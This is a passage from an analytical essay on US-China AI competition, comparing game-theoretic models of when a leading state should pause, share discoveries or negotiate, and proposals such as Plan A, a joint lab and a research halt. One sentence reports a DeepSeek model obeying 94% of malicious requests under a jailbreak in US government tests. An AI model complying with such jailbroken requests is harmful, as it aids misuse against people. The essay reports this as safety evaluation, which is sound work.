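With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moved at 90% of full speed, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger would sustain restraint.

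In the middle range, the leader's best choice depends on what it expects the follower to do. In one example, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 per unit of its current profit by racing at once, and 0.3396 by slowing down if its rival never does. Slowing down is better if the rival will also stop racing once it catches up.

The leader still loses something through this kind of restraint, because the follower catches up without accepting inspection or giving anything in return. A leader that plans to pause that long should at least try to get something in exchange. It also needs to see what its rival is doing. If a firm can hide new models for six months and safety moves at half speed, it can cheat and build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone notices. In the middle range, this can be enough to destroy the arrangement, which is a good argument for Amodei's embedded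 evaluators. But Fudenberg and Koh leave out leaks and compounding, and both would change how much the leader loses by pausing.

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) and a moratorium. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. A state that pauses has no such risk but moves more slowly. The model's four variables are the capability gap, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and the uncertainty about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence.

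Let C be the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1, and let p be the leader's chance of winning if both sides make the same choice. With winner-takes-all stakes and low uncertainty, their formulas say the leader will join a pausing rival if

*C ≥ 5.2 × (1 − p) − 1*

and will pause even beside a racing rival if

*C ≥ 19.7 × (1 − p) − 1*

For the follower, p replaces 1 − p. The table shows how large C must be before each side pauses.

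| Leader's chance of winning | Leader, if the follower pauses | Leader, if the follower races | Follower, if the leader pauses | Follower, if the leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 75% | 0.3 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 13.8 |
| 90% | Always pauses | 1.0 | 3.7 | 16.8 |

If both states put C at 3, then at 75% each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. At 90%, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, but the follower races because the leader's pause is its best chance to overtake. So a bigger lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. The leader may then have to offer the follower something, though the follower might not accept.

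These results are only suggestive. The 15% figure is loosely based on expert surveys. A state that "pauses" can still win, so pausing here is closer to very careful development than to a ban. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### When a large lead invites an attack

Under the rule so far, a higher q is always better for the leader, but this may be wrong for very large leads. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that a state that expects American AI to threaten its survival might attack before that happens, even at some risk of nuclear war.

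Patell and Guest say it isn't at all clear that AI could give any state such dominance, but a government that fears the possibility may act on it anyway. Private ownership of the technology does little to reduce that fear. Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

An attack could range from sabotage to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described how the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres might keep both sides from trying for dominance. Patell and Guest place these three writers at the high end of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and note that other researchers think it far less likely.

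Enlarging its lead can leave the leader worse off if the larger lead brings even a moderate chance of attack. With q at 0.95, holding on is worth about 67. If that lead carries a 20% chance of an attack that leaves the leader with 10, the value falls to about 55. A smaller lead, with q at 0.8 and no attack, is worth 57.

Justen objects that a state far enough ahead can break a promise not to destroy its rival. A peaceful government could also lose the next election to one that wouldn't keep the promise. Patell and Guest think partial reassurance might still work, because a real rival would be unsure whether dominance was possible, whether the United States was close to it, or whether Washington would abuse it. The rival might also expect to catch up later. Reassurance would then only have to make waiting look safer than attacking.

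### The case for holding on

The best argument for holding on is that the rival, China, has a repressive government. Such governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and Anthropic warns that AI could remove that need. Anthropic cites the Chinese Communist Party's surveillance of Xinjiang as an early example. A deal that strengthens Chinese AI could do lasting harm to people who have no say in it.

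Anthropic also doubts that Chinese developers would be careful. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results. In American government tests that used a common trick for getting past safeguards, a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. If the two countries were nearly level, companies on both sides would also feel more pressure to skip safety work, and a deal that closed the gap and then collapsed would create that pressure.

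Inspectors also could not yet reliably catch cheating. Fist and colleagues report that, by some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people worldwide work on technology for verifying how AI chips are used.

Distrust doesn't always favour holding on. If the leader thinks China would misuse its share, it might value the shared outcome at 40 instead of 60, which lowers the threshold for q from 0.75 to 0.46. But that leader should also fear a Chinese victory more. If it values losing at −50 instead of 10, the threshold rises from 0.46 to 0.68, because a deal protects it against losing. Distrust favours holding on mainly when the leader is confident of winning, or when the deal would make a Chinese victory more likely.

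Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A small advantage in models doesn't obviously turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. And if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States would still control it. This is a good reply to anyone who scores sole success at 100 without counting the risk of losing control. It is a weaker reply to the worry about repression, because repression doesn't require a military victory.

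Lifland would treat holding on to the lead as the fallback. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. American developers would resume only if Beijing seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. The weakness of this plan is that the talks could fail after using up much of the lead. Six months of negotiation during a full pause would take most of a catch-up time of eight or nine months. Negotiating while development continues more slowly, as Amodei prefers, would preserve more of the lead but might do less to convince Beijing that the United States is serious.

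## Finding the leads at which both sides would accept a deal

Both the leader and the follower must agree to a deal, so an adviser can use Stafford and Trager's model in *The IAEA Solution* to find the leads at which both would accept one. The paper is a draft from July 2022, marked preliminary. GovAI, the centre where Stafford worked, still gives that version in its publication list, *International institutions and agreements*.

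### The model

Two states accumulate discoveries in "basic" AI, meaning ordinary advances that are useful as soon as they arrive. The gap is the number of discoveries the leader has that the follower lacks. Eventually, one discovery will be transformative AI, a breakthrough big enough to end the contest. Neither state knows how many discoveries this will take, but both know the chance that the next discovery at the frontier will be transformative.

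Each period has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident, which harms both states equally.
3. If a state has reached transformative AI, the game ends. The winner collects a prize in every later period, and the loser pays a cost in every later period.
4. Otherwise, the state that is ahead can give the other some, all or none of the discoveries it lacks.

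Both states also earn money from what they know. While only the leader has a discovery, it gets the full value every period. Once both have it, they get half each, so by sharing, the leader permanently gives up half of the discovery's value. The follower can use a shared discovery without risking a failure, because the leader has already tested it.

Without a deal, the states may end up in a perpetual race, in which both do research until one of them wins, or a limited race, in which a state that falls too far behind gives up.

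Under the proposed pact, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, which keeps the gap constant. The leader doesn't hand anything over when it reaches transformative AI. If the leader withholds a discovery it owes, or the follower does any research, both go back to racing and never cooperate again. This threat is called a grim trigger in game theory.

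Under the deal, the leader is certain to win and suffers fewer failures, because nobody else is trying out untested technology. The follower gives up its chance of winning in return for a growing stock of free knowledge.

### The example with gaps of one, two and three

In the main example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery each period, and each new discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. On average, the breakthrough is ten discoveries, or 25 periods, away. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 4. One state's research causes each side an expected harm of 0.25 per period. The discount factor is 0.95, so a payoff of 1 next period is worth 0.95 now, and a payoff of 1 in every future period is worth 19 now.

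Under the deal, the follower has a 36% chance each period of receiving a discovery worth 0.45 × 19 = 8.55 to it. It has a 4% chance of losing the contest, which costs it 4 × 19 = 76. Its expected result per period is

*−0.25 + 0.36 × 8.55 − 0.04 × 76 = −0.212*

The deal has a 96% chance of continuing after each period, so the follower's total is −0.212 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.96), or about −2.4. The result of a race depends on the gap. Solving the model for each gap gives these totals, counting only future gains and losses:

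| Gap | Follower accepts the deal | Follower races | Leader shares | Leader keeps its discoveries and races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 35.3 | 32.2 | Follower refuses |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 35.3 | 34.5 | Both accept |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 35.3 | 35.8 | Leader refuses |

These results match those Stafford and Trager report. The leader's columns show its position just after a discovery, when it decides whether to share. At gaps above three, keeping its discoveries is worth even more to the leader, so it still refuses. The follower accepts at a gap of two even though it expects to lose, because racing from that far behind would be worse. The leader accepts by a margin of only about 2%.

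A gap of two discoveries doesn't correspond to any particular number of months. The leader needs about five periods to make two discoveries. If the 25 periods until transformative AI lasted two and a half years, those five periods would be a six-month lag, which looks close to the American lead. But each state would then value a payoff a year away at 40% less than the same payoff today, which seems far too impatient for a government. The example shows how the limits on a deal arise, but we can't use it to judge whether a six-month lead falls within them.

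### When a large gap is enough

A follower may drop out of a race when the lead is so big that it can't win. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect and find that it depends on how much ordinary AI is worth, because a follower with no chance of winning still gains from ordinary discoveries. In the example, one period of research costs the follower 1, plus 0.25 in expected harm. It also brings a 40% chance of permanently gaining half a discovery's value, and that chance is worth 3.8 times a discovery's value per period. The follower therefore keeps doing research, however far behind it is, if a discovery is worth more than about 0.33 per period.

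Above that value, a large gap can still prevent a race if the leader is willing to share to avoid the follower's failures. In the example, the leader is willing to share at any gap if a discovery is worth no more than 0.5. Above 0.5, the leader stops sharing once it is far enough ahead. A deal then requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

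The next table changes the value of a discovery and keeps the example's other numbers. Only the 0.9 row is from the original paper.

| Value of a discovery per period | Gaps at which both accept |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | The follower gives up without a deal if it is far enough behind |
| 0.4 | 2 or more |
| 0.6 | 2 to 5 |
| 0.8 | 2 or 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 |
| 1.1 | None |

More dangerous research makes a deal easier to reach. If the expected harm per period rises from 0.25 to 0.45 in the original example, both sides accept at every gap of two or more.

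The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also partly supports the Hopeless Laggard effect. The model is about when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the follower isn't very capable, or the rivalry is only moderately hostile, the follower uses the risky technology only if it catches up.

Being behind probably won't make China give up, since its economy gains from cheap AI whether or not it reaches transformative AI first. So there is probably some lead beyond which the United States would no longer want to share, unless the shared danger is large.

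### Why higher stakes can help

The pact works in this middle range only if the stakes are high. When Stafford and Trager lower the loser's cost from 4 to 1, the follower accepts at every gap, because losing no longer matters much. But the leader also has less to fear from a race, so it refuses at every gap.

Raising the loser's cost makes the leader more willing to pay for a certain victory, so it will share from further ahead. It also makes the follower more reluctant to concede. These are the limits for different costs, with everything else as in the example:

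| Loser's cost per period | Smallest gap the follower accepts | Largest gap the leader accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 |

As the stakes rise, the range widens a little and moves towards larger gaps, so higher stakes can make a deal possible at a large lead while ruling one out at a small lead. The range doesn't always widen smoothly. At a cost of 3, the limits narrowly fail to overlap because gaps come in whole discoveries.

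The range also moves as transformative AI gets closer. If each discovery has a 20% chance of being the breakthrough instead of 10%, both sides would accept a deal only at a gap of three. At 5%, there is no gap at which both would accept, because the leader has too little to fear. So a lead that would support a deal today could be too small later, even if it hasn't changed.

In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) find that very strong rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing breakthroughs. The apparent conflict with Stafford and Trager probably comes from what the leader gets for its knowledge. Under the pact, the rival stops its research in return, and this is worth more to the leader as the prize grows. If the rival stays in the race, a bigger prize only gives the leader more to lose by sharing.

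How much is at stake in a race is also separate from how likely a tiny lead is to decide the winner. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a tiny lead is likely to be decisive.

### Why knowledge can work where cash fails

Instead of sharing its discoveries, the leader could pay the follower to stop its research. A single payment up front fails because the follower can take the money and continue anyway. The problem with regular payments is that each discovery the leader makes widens its lead, so it fears a race less and will pay less to avoid one.

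Suppose the follower would give up on its own at a gap of ten. Once the gap reaches ten, the leader can stop paying without starting a race. The follower foresees this, so it will quit the deal and start racing at nine, while it still has some chance. The leader foresees that and stops paying at eight. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so neither side signs the deal.

Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the follower can restart the race from the same distance at any time. The leader therefore always has a reason to keep its promise. A leader that wants its promises to be credible must accept that its lead in knowledge won't grow.

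Cash can be the better offer when discoveries are rare, because the payments then last long enough for the follower to accept, and for some values only a cash deal works. Knowledge has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably still far off. Ordinary AI progress was fast in 2026, but many forecasters no longer expect transformative AI to be far off, so this argument for sharing knowledge is weaker than it was in 2022.

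*The IAEA Solution* mentions API access as another way to compensate the follower without giving it the underlying knowledge. This would probably have the same weakness as cash. The follower would benefit from the leader's models without getting any closer to building its own, and the leader could withdraw access once it was far enough ahead.

### What imperfect monitoring changes

The main model assumes that each state can see what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager also consider two versions in which one side cannot monitor the other.

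In one, the follower can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. It can't openly use what it finds, and a failure would reveal the secret research. For some parameter values the follower gains by cheating, and a leader that expects this refuses the deal. For others the follower is better off honest, for example when transformative AI is many periods away or failures do a lot of damage. Sometimes it would choose honesty even with no chance of getting caught, because receiving the leader's discoveries spares it from doing the research itself.

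In the other version, the follower can't see when the leader makes a discovery, so the leader hands one over on a fixed schedule, say every five periods. This can work if ordinary discoveries are moderately frequent and valuable, and if transformative AI is unlikely to arrive soon. But the leader may have a run of bad luck and find the gap has closed when the next transfer is due. The follower can't tell bad luck from cheating, so the deal collapses even if the leader hasn't cheated.

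Stafford and Trager think a chance to cheat slightly might even help, because it could persuade a reluctant follower to sign. They expect large-scale cheating to show up in hiring and purchases. That was more reassuring in 2022 than it is now, because AI systems can do a growing share of the research without new hires. Chips are therefore the main thing left to watch. Hidden capabilities also weaken the restraint that Fudenberg and Koh model. Neither model supports signing a deal with no inspection, and Stafford and Trager say that real agreements will often need some way to detect cheating.

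### Testing the pact under less tidy conditions

Stafford and Trager don't answer the questions in this part. The numbers come from changing one assumption at a time in their example, and the rest is inference.

**Leaks.** Suppose that during a race one of the leader's discoveries leaks to the follower in about one period in ten, and that a deal would replace these leaks rather than add to them. The leader then accepts a deal at any gap, because racing is worth much less to it. The follower accepts only at gaps of eight or more, up from two without leaks. In Gan's model, leaks grow with the gap, which would make a distant follower even harder to satisfy.

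The leader gains so much from a deal that it could offer better terms, but handing over extra discoveries shrinks the gap and makes racing more attractive to the follower. Reducing leaks before the talks would avoid that problem, which is a better reason for security than wanting a bigger lead.

Returns compound when better AI speeds up research, so a state that is behind also makes discoveries more slowly. Suppose the follower's chance of a discovery falls from 40% to 20% whenever it is behind. At a gap of one, racing is worth about −20 to the follower, so it would gladly accept the deal. But the leader gets 53 from keeping its discoveries and 35 from sharing them, so it refuses at every gap. If both sides expect compounding to start later, the leader may still be willing to deal now, but the follower has reason to doubt that the leader will keep sharing once compounding starts.

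This test leaves out any extra danger from faster research. It also treats failures as losses that both sides survive. A leader that fears a catastrophe would value the follower's restraint more, but it would also have to worry about its own research, which the pact allows to continue at full speed.

The pact treats each state as a single decision-maker, but neither government fully controls its companies. One defiant company on either side could trigger the pact's punishment, a permanent return to racing. A more forgiving punishment, such as suspending transfers until the company stops, would probably suit real governments better.

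A third country that kept racing would make the deal worth less to the leader, since the leader would no longer be sure of winning. That country might also get shared discoveries through the follower. Separate pacts with each rival might not solve this, because if the results for pairs of states carried over, a leader with rivals one, two and three discoveries behind could sign only with the one two discoveries behind. But many countries joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, so having more than two parties doesn't rule out a bargain.

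The pact assumes that an older discovery moves the follower forward by exactly one step. A tool that also sped up the follower's later research would help it more. In the example, if such a tool brought the follower from two discoveries behind to the equivalent of one, it would prefer to race and the deal would end. A leader should therefore be much more cautious about sharing an AI research assistant than an equally old medical model.

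Technology that strengthens the follower's armed forces creates a similar problem. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) study transfers of dual-use (civilian and military) technology between a leader and a follower that both spend on arms. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (2022) uses a related model of two such countries and finds that the leader might refuse to transfer a general-purpose technology. AI is one of the most general-purpose technologies, so a leader has good reason to offer narrow parts of it.

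A deal that satisfies both governments can still be bad for everyone else. Stafford and Trager note that a complete ban might be better for the most dangerous technologies, and that delaying very beneficial ones could harm other countries more than the added safety helps them.

### What companies do with a lead

Economists have studied similar choices between firms since the 1980s. The closest parallel is *Deterrence by market sharing* (Gallini, 1984), in which an established firm licenses its technology to a potential competitor. The firm gives up part of its market so that the competitor has less reason to invent something better and take a larger part.

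Licensing doesn't always reduce research, however. Gallini and Winter (1985), in *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, find that licensing discourages research when one firm starts with much lower production costs than the other, but encourages it when their costs are similar. This fits the pact's failure at small gaps.

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *On the Licensing of Innovations*, find that firms don't license major innovations, while equally efficient firms tend to license minor ones. Similarly, the leader in the pact hands over older discoveries and keeps the breakthrough.

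Erkal and Minehart (2008), in *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development*, study sharing during the race itself. Two firms work through the same research steps, and the one ahead can sell a completed step to the other. They share if this raises their combined profit. Once the leading firm has finished and the other has one step left, the condition is

*2 × profit of each firm when both sell > profit of a single seller − the follower's research cost*

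Suppose a single seller earns 3 a year, two competing sellers earn 1 each, and research costs 0.5. The left side is 2 and the right side is 2.5, so the firms don't share.

Now suppose there are two steps and the leading firm has finished only the first. The other firm might still finish before it, in which case sharing brings the single seller's profit forward. If each firm completes half a step a year on average and the interest rate is 20%, this possibility gets a weight of 0.34, and the net gain from sharing is

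*0.34 × (3 + 0.5) + 0.66 × (2 − 2.5) = 0.86*

so the firms share. The published version, Erkal and Minehart (2014), in *Optimal Technology Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of R&D*, confirms that firms usually share less as they approach the market. The pattern can reverse when competition would leave both with very low profits, because the leader may refuse early on in the hope that the follower will quit.

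When research takes three steps, a firm two steps ahead may refuse to share where a firm one step ahead would agree, because the firm with the larger lead would lose more time as the only seller.

| Model | Small lead | Large lead |
|---|---|---|
| Stafford and Trager | Follower refuses to stop | Leader refuses to share if ordinary AI is valuable |
| Gallini and Winter | Licensing encourages research | Licensing discourages research |
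| Katz and Shapiro | Firms tend to license minor innovations | Firms keep major innovations |
| Erkal and Minehart | Firms are more willing to share | Firms are less willing to share |

(For Katz and Shapiro, the size of the lead means the size of the innovation.)

In most of these models, a leader becomes less willing to share as its lead grows. Their results for small leads differ because the bargains differ. In Erkal and Minehart's model, the follower stays in the race, so sharing with a close rival mainly saves both of them duplicated work. Stafford and Trager's model requires the follower to stop, and a close rival has the most to lose by stopping. When the lead is very small, an adviser might therefore look for exchanges that let both sides continue, such as joint safety research, and wait to request a halt until the follower is further behind.

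The pact might also work at larger leads if the follower paid for each discovery, as companies do in the licensing models. In the current pact, the follower offers only restraint. At a gap of three, the leader refuses because the deal would leave it 0.5 worse off, while the follower would gain 5.8. If the follower paid about 0.45 for each discovery, less than half the cost of one period's research, the leader would accept at any gap, and the follower would still prefer the deal at gaps of two or more. This deal wouldn't collapse like the cash deal, because the follower would still receive knowledge and so remain a threat. Companies can rely on courts to enforce such a payment, but two states would have to exchange the payment and the discovery at the same time. The payment wouldn't have to be money.

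## Choosing what to share and what to ask for it

Under Stafford and Trager's pact, the leader shares older discoveries and the follower stops its research. A real leader can offer anything from medicines to a shared laboratory, and can ask for anything from accident reports to a complete halt. To compare offers, an adviser needs to know how much each would shorten the lead and how much it would improve safety.

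### What a shared method is worth

Because methods leak, a deal only brings them forward. If every method leaked after the same delay,

*months gained by the follower = delay without a deal − age of the method when the leader shares it*

The table applies this to a leader that is six months ahead and whose methods leak after 7.5 months, the middle case for 2026. The lag then settles at about 0.8 times the delay. The last column shows how far the follower's concessions must cut a 30% risk of catastrophe before sharing beats holding on, if both sides keep competing but more carefully. It uses the invented scores from the decision rule (100 for sole success, 10 for losing, 0 for catastrophe).

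| Methods the leader shares | Months gained | Lag settles at | Risk must fall below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older than 12 months | 0 | 6 months | No cut needed |
| Older than 6 months | 1.5 | 4.8 months | 26% |
| Older than 3 months | 4.5 | 2.4 months | 17% |
| All, immediately | 7.5 | 0 | 3.5% |

The leader loses nothing by sharing year-old methods, but it can't get anything in return for them because they have already leaked. If methods leaked after three months, even three-month-old ones would be worthless in a trade, so a leader with poor security can trade only its newest work.

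The last row is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that the whole lead comes from methods. By the earlier estimate, five times as much compute would keep the leader four to seven months ahead even if both sides had the same methods. If four months of the lead survived, the risk would only have to fall below 24%. A leader that has far more chips, and keeps them, can therefore share its methods much more freely.

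### Seven packages

| Package | What the follower gains | Effect on the lead | What the leader can't take back | Return that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money or services | Income, medicines, energy | Almost none, unless the money buys chips | Past deliveries | Accident reports, a crisis hotline |
| Use of models without weights | Work from a stronger system | Shrinks through distillation and faster research | Answers already given | A pause that lasts as long as the access |
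| Defensive tools | Protection from attacks or disease | Small if the tools are narrow | Any copy the follower holds | No theft of weights, limits on one kind of weapon |
| Safety research | Better control of its own AI | Small, with exceptions | All of it | The follower's own safety results |
| Methods older than a set date | A head start on each method | Lag falls towards 0.8 times the cut-off | All of it | Inspections and a cap on training |
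| All methods | The leader's current research | Falls to what compute supports, and compounding helps both sides | All of it | A joint speed limit covering nearly all chips |
| Joint laboratory | An equal place at the frontier | Disappears | The knowledge, and usually the weights | No frontier work outside the laboratory |

Money can buy only modest concessions. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that no amount of economic pain will make a state give up an interest it considers existential, so the request must be one it can grant without doing so. Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says China is extremely unlikely to accept real limits on its ability to catch up, and lists looser export controls as one way to change its position. But chips are a poor thing to trade, because exporting them erodes the part of the American lead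 that would survive if Washington shared methods.

Access to a model is easier to control. A leader with a six-month lead can share a model three months behind its best, which is still three months ahead of the follower's. Even perfect distillation would only bring the follower up to that older model. However, Justen notes in *Sharing the AI Windfall* that benefits the leader can withdraw require more trust from the follower, so it makes sense to exchange them for concessions the follower can also withdraw. In Justen's example, China halts part of its AI programme without dismantling it, so it can restart if Washington breaks the deal.

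Justen also suggests giving rivals narrow defensive models if they stop certain high-risk work and don't steal weights. But a model that finds software flaws for repair can also find them for an attack, so the leader might do better to share the repairs instead. Rewards for slowing down could also encourage a state to speed up first, so that it has more to give up. The leader could discourage this by comparing the state's work with what it was doing at a date before the talks began.

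Safety research is the easiest thing to give away. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. It compares sharing safety solutions to America's Cold War decision to share information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Safety techniques that also make models more capable are harder to give away. Training on human feedback, for example, made chatbots both better behaved and much more useful.

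China has safety work to offer in return. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's. Carnegie considers a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable and recommends talks limited to extreme risks. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the two countries tell each other where their main data centres are and what their unreleased models can do. This would be a fairly balanced first exchange because neither side could take the information back, and inspectors would need much of it later.

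### Plan A: open research and guarded weights

The most detailed proposal for sharing methods is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. It recommends a US-China agreement called Plan A, under which both countries avoid a runaway loop of AI-driven research and delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two governments would locate an estimated 98.5% of AI chips and move them to data centres that both could inspect. They would also raise the limit on AI capabilities in both countries at the same pace. Companies would publish nearly all their research immediately but keep their model weights secret.

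Plan A separates two kinds of data centre. Inference centres run approved models for customers, who can send any request but receive only checked outputs. Research centres train models and run experiments. Each keeps its weights and some training data in a closed database that no human can view directly. A second database holds the code, the prompts and the models' written reasoning, and anyone can request material from it. The public can also rent compute in the research centres and experiment on unfinished models. Companies still own the machines, and American and Chinese auditors check that the logs are complete.

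To protect the weights, each research centre limits outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. At that speed, a thief could still copy out a model the size of Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, in 32 days. Theft over the network would take decades, as Astral Codex Ten claims, only if the model were more than 200 times larger. Users also have to bid for the outgoing capacity, and the centre publishes a copy of everything it sends. These rules protect the weights better than the speed limit does, because a thief would have to hide weeks of traffic that anyone could inspect.

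Plan A also considers more secretive versions, and gives very rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under each. The last column assumes that algorithms improve sixfold a year and that a secret project learns only from leaks.

| Version | Who sees the research | Progress that leaks | Lead in algorithmic efficiency over a secret project after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
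| Total transparency | Everyone | 67% | 1.8-fold |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site, with redacted reports for everyone else | 47% | 2.6-fold |
| Strict secrecy | Researchers and auditors who can't leave or send messages out | 14% | 4.7-fold |

The progress that stays put under total transparency is mostly in huge datasets.

The authors accept the extra leakage mainly because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. If the research is public, academics, courts and rival companies can check a developer's safety claims. Otherwise officials have to rely largely on experts employed by the companies they regulate. A developer would also have less reason to try a risky new method if its competitors could copy it immediately. And strict secrecy would be extremely hard to achieve.

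Plan A tries to limit the damage by slowing the discovery of new algorithms, so that most progress comes from more compute, which inspectors can count. Openness alone may not slow discovery much, because researchers like to publish. According to a commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement, co-author Romeo Dean has conceded that most of the slowdown must come from regulation.

A METR researcher writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that openness would help METR find problems it hasn't thought of, which is hard now because it has to justify its questions to AI companies in advance. But the researcher accepts that total transparency would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead, and expects governments to settle for outside audits. Filtered transparency seems the better opening offer for a leader, since inspectors from both countries could still verify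 the deal and less than half of new progress would leak.

Publishing methods is also the part of Plan A that nobody can reverse. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its authors, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if the deal collapses, both countries should destroy any data centres built after it was made, so that they can't restart the race with more compute. But they would still know everything they had learned from each other.

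### Could both governments accept Plan A?

Friedman argues that Plan A would attract Beijing by offering access to algorithms, time to catch up, and a place near the frontier, and that these same terms would make it unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspections wouldn't help, because the dispute is about who gains.

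*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that China would agree because the status quo is terrible for it and gets worse as the United States stays ahead. This answers only the Chinese half of Friedman's objection. The response also predicts that Plan A would cut AI companies' profits dramatically, which would give those companies a strong reason to lobby against it. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz concedes that terms both sides would accept will be hard to find, but notes that many agreements look impossible until the pressure becomes great enough.

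Friedman's objection is probably right if the US government expects to win a race safely. It is much weaker if the government believes the race could easily end in catastrophe, because slowing down then benefits the United States even if its lead disappears.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half a deal because it has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, American ones want to ban it, and the two presidents yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban. If they had not agreed, their last resort would have been to destroy each other's data centres. Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thinks openness with case-by-case bargaining is still a big improvement on the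 present.

A leader can't judge the value of a concession without knowing who decides how the follower may use it. One solution would be to keep a disputed technique banned until both governments approve it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a mutual veto like this as an option. The leader could abuse the veto by blocking techniques that would help the follower catch up, but both sides would at least know that a technique stays banned if talks fail.

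The same critic doubts that China would want Plan A at all. The American lead is perhaps eight months, and China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots and electricity. Kokotajlo accepts that China would have less reason to sign if it expected to catch up, but the United States would then have more reason to sign.

### A joint laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging two leading developers, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. The U.S. and Chinese governments would direct their AI investment to the new laboratory, which would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would split the compute for running AI about equally.

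Goldstein and Salib reject a simple promise to share models, because either country could secretly keep a better one. They also reject disarmament, because it would sacrifice AI's civilian benefits. The shared laboratory they propose is meant to solve both problems by being the best in the world, so that neither country has to fear missing out. But a country could still run a better laboratory in secret. The paper on hardware guarantees notes that a shared project would need proof that nobody was developing frontier AI outside it.

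The compute split would probably be Washington's largest concession. If the United States has 75 units of compute and China has 15, an equal split gives each 45, cutting American capacity by 40% and tripling China's. Without the split, the United States could run five times as many copies of the shared model as China. Beijing would know that Washington could cut off China's share if it were hosted on American soil.

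The partners would also have to agree on who makes decisions. Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers voting rules for a project among allies, including one vote per country and extra votes for larger contributions. With only two members, one vote per country produces deadlocks, and extra votes for larger contributions would probably give the United States control.

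### Halting research instead of sharing it

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose that the leader give up its advantage by stopping work on more capable AI. Their draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also bans research that would make general AI more capable. People could keep using existing models, and inspectors would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s.

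The training limit wouldn't work for long without the research ban. At the historical rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, developers need a third as much compute each year as the year before to reach the same ability. In about four years, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations could match today's runs of 10²⁶. At Ho and colleagues' faster rate, it would take two and a half years.

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement cedes the American lead. They argue that racing is more dangerous, and that an American pause without China would gain only about six months. In the short run, though, a halt would mostly preserve the gap, because American companies could keep using their existing models while Chinese companies couldn't train equivalents. Salib expects Beijing to refuse that kind of permanent second place. The United States could make the offer more attractive by giving China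 monitored use of the best existing American models.

### Choosing a package for three leaders

We can use the same scores to choose packages for three imaginary leading states. For each, the required fall in risk is the minimum return that would justify the offer.

| | Small, eroding lead | Large, stable lead | Small lead about to compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead today | 4 months | 18 months | 6 months |
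| Delay before methods leak | 3 months | 22.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Value of holding on | 45 | 67 | 54 |
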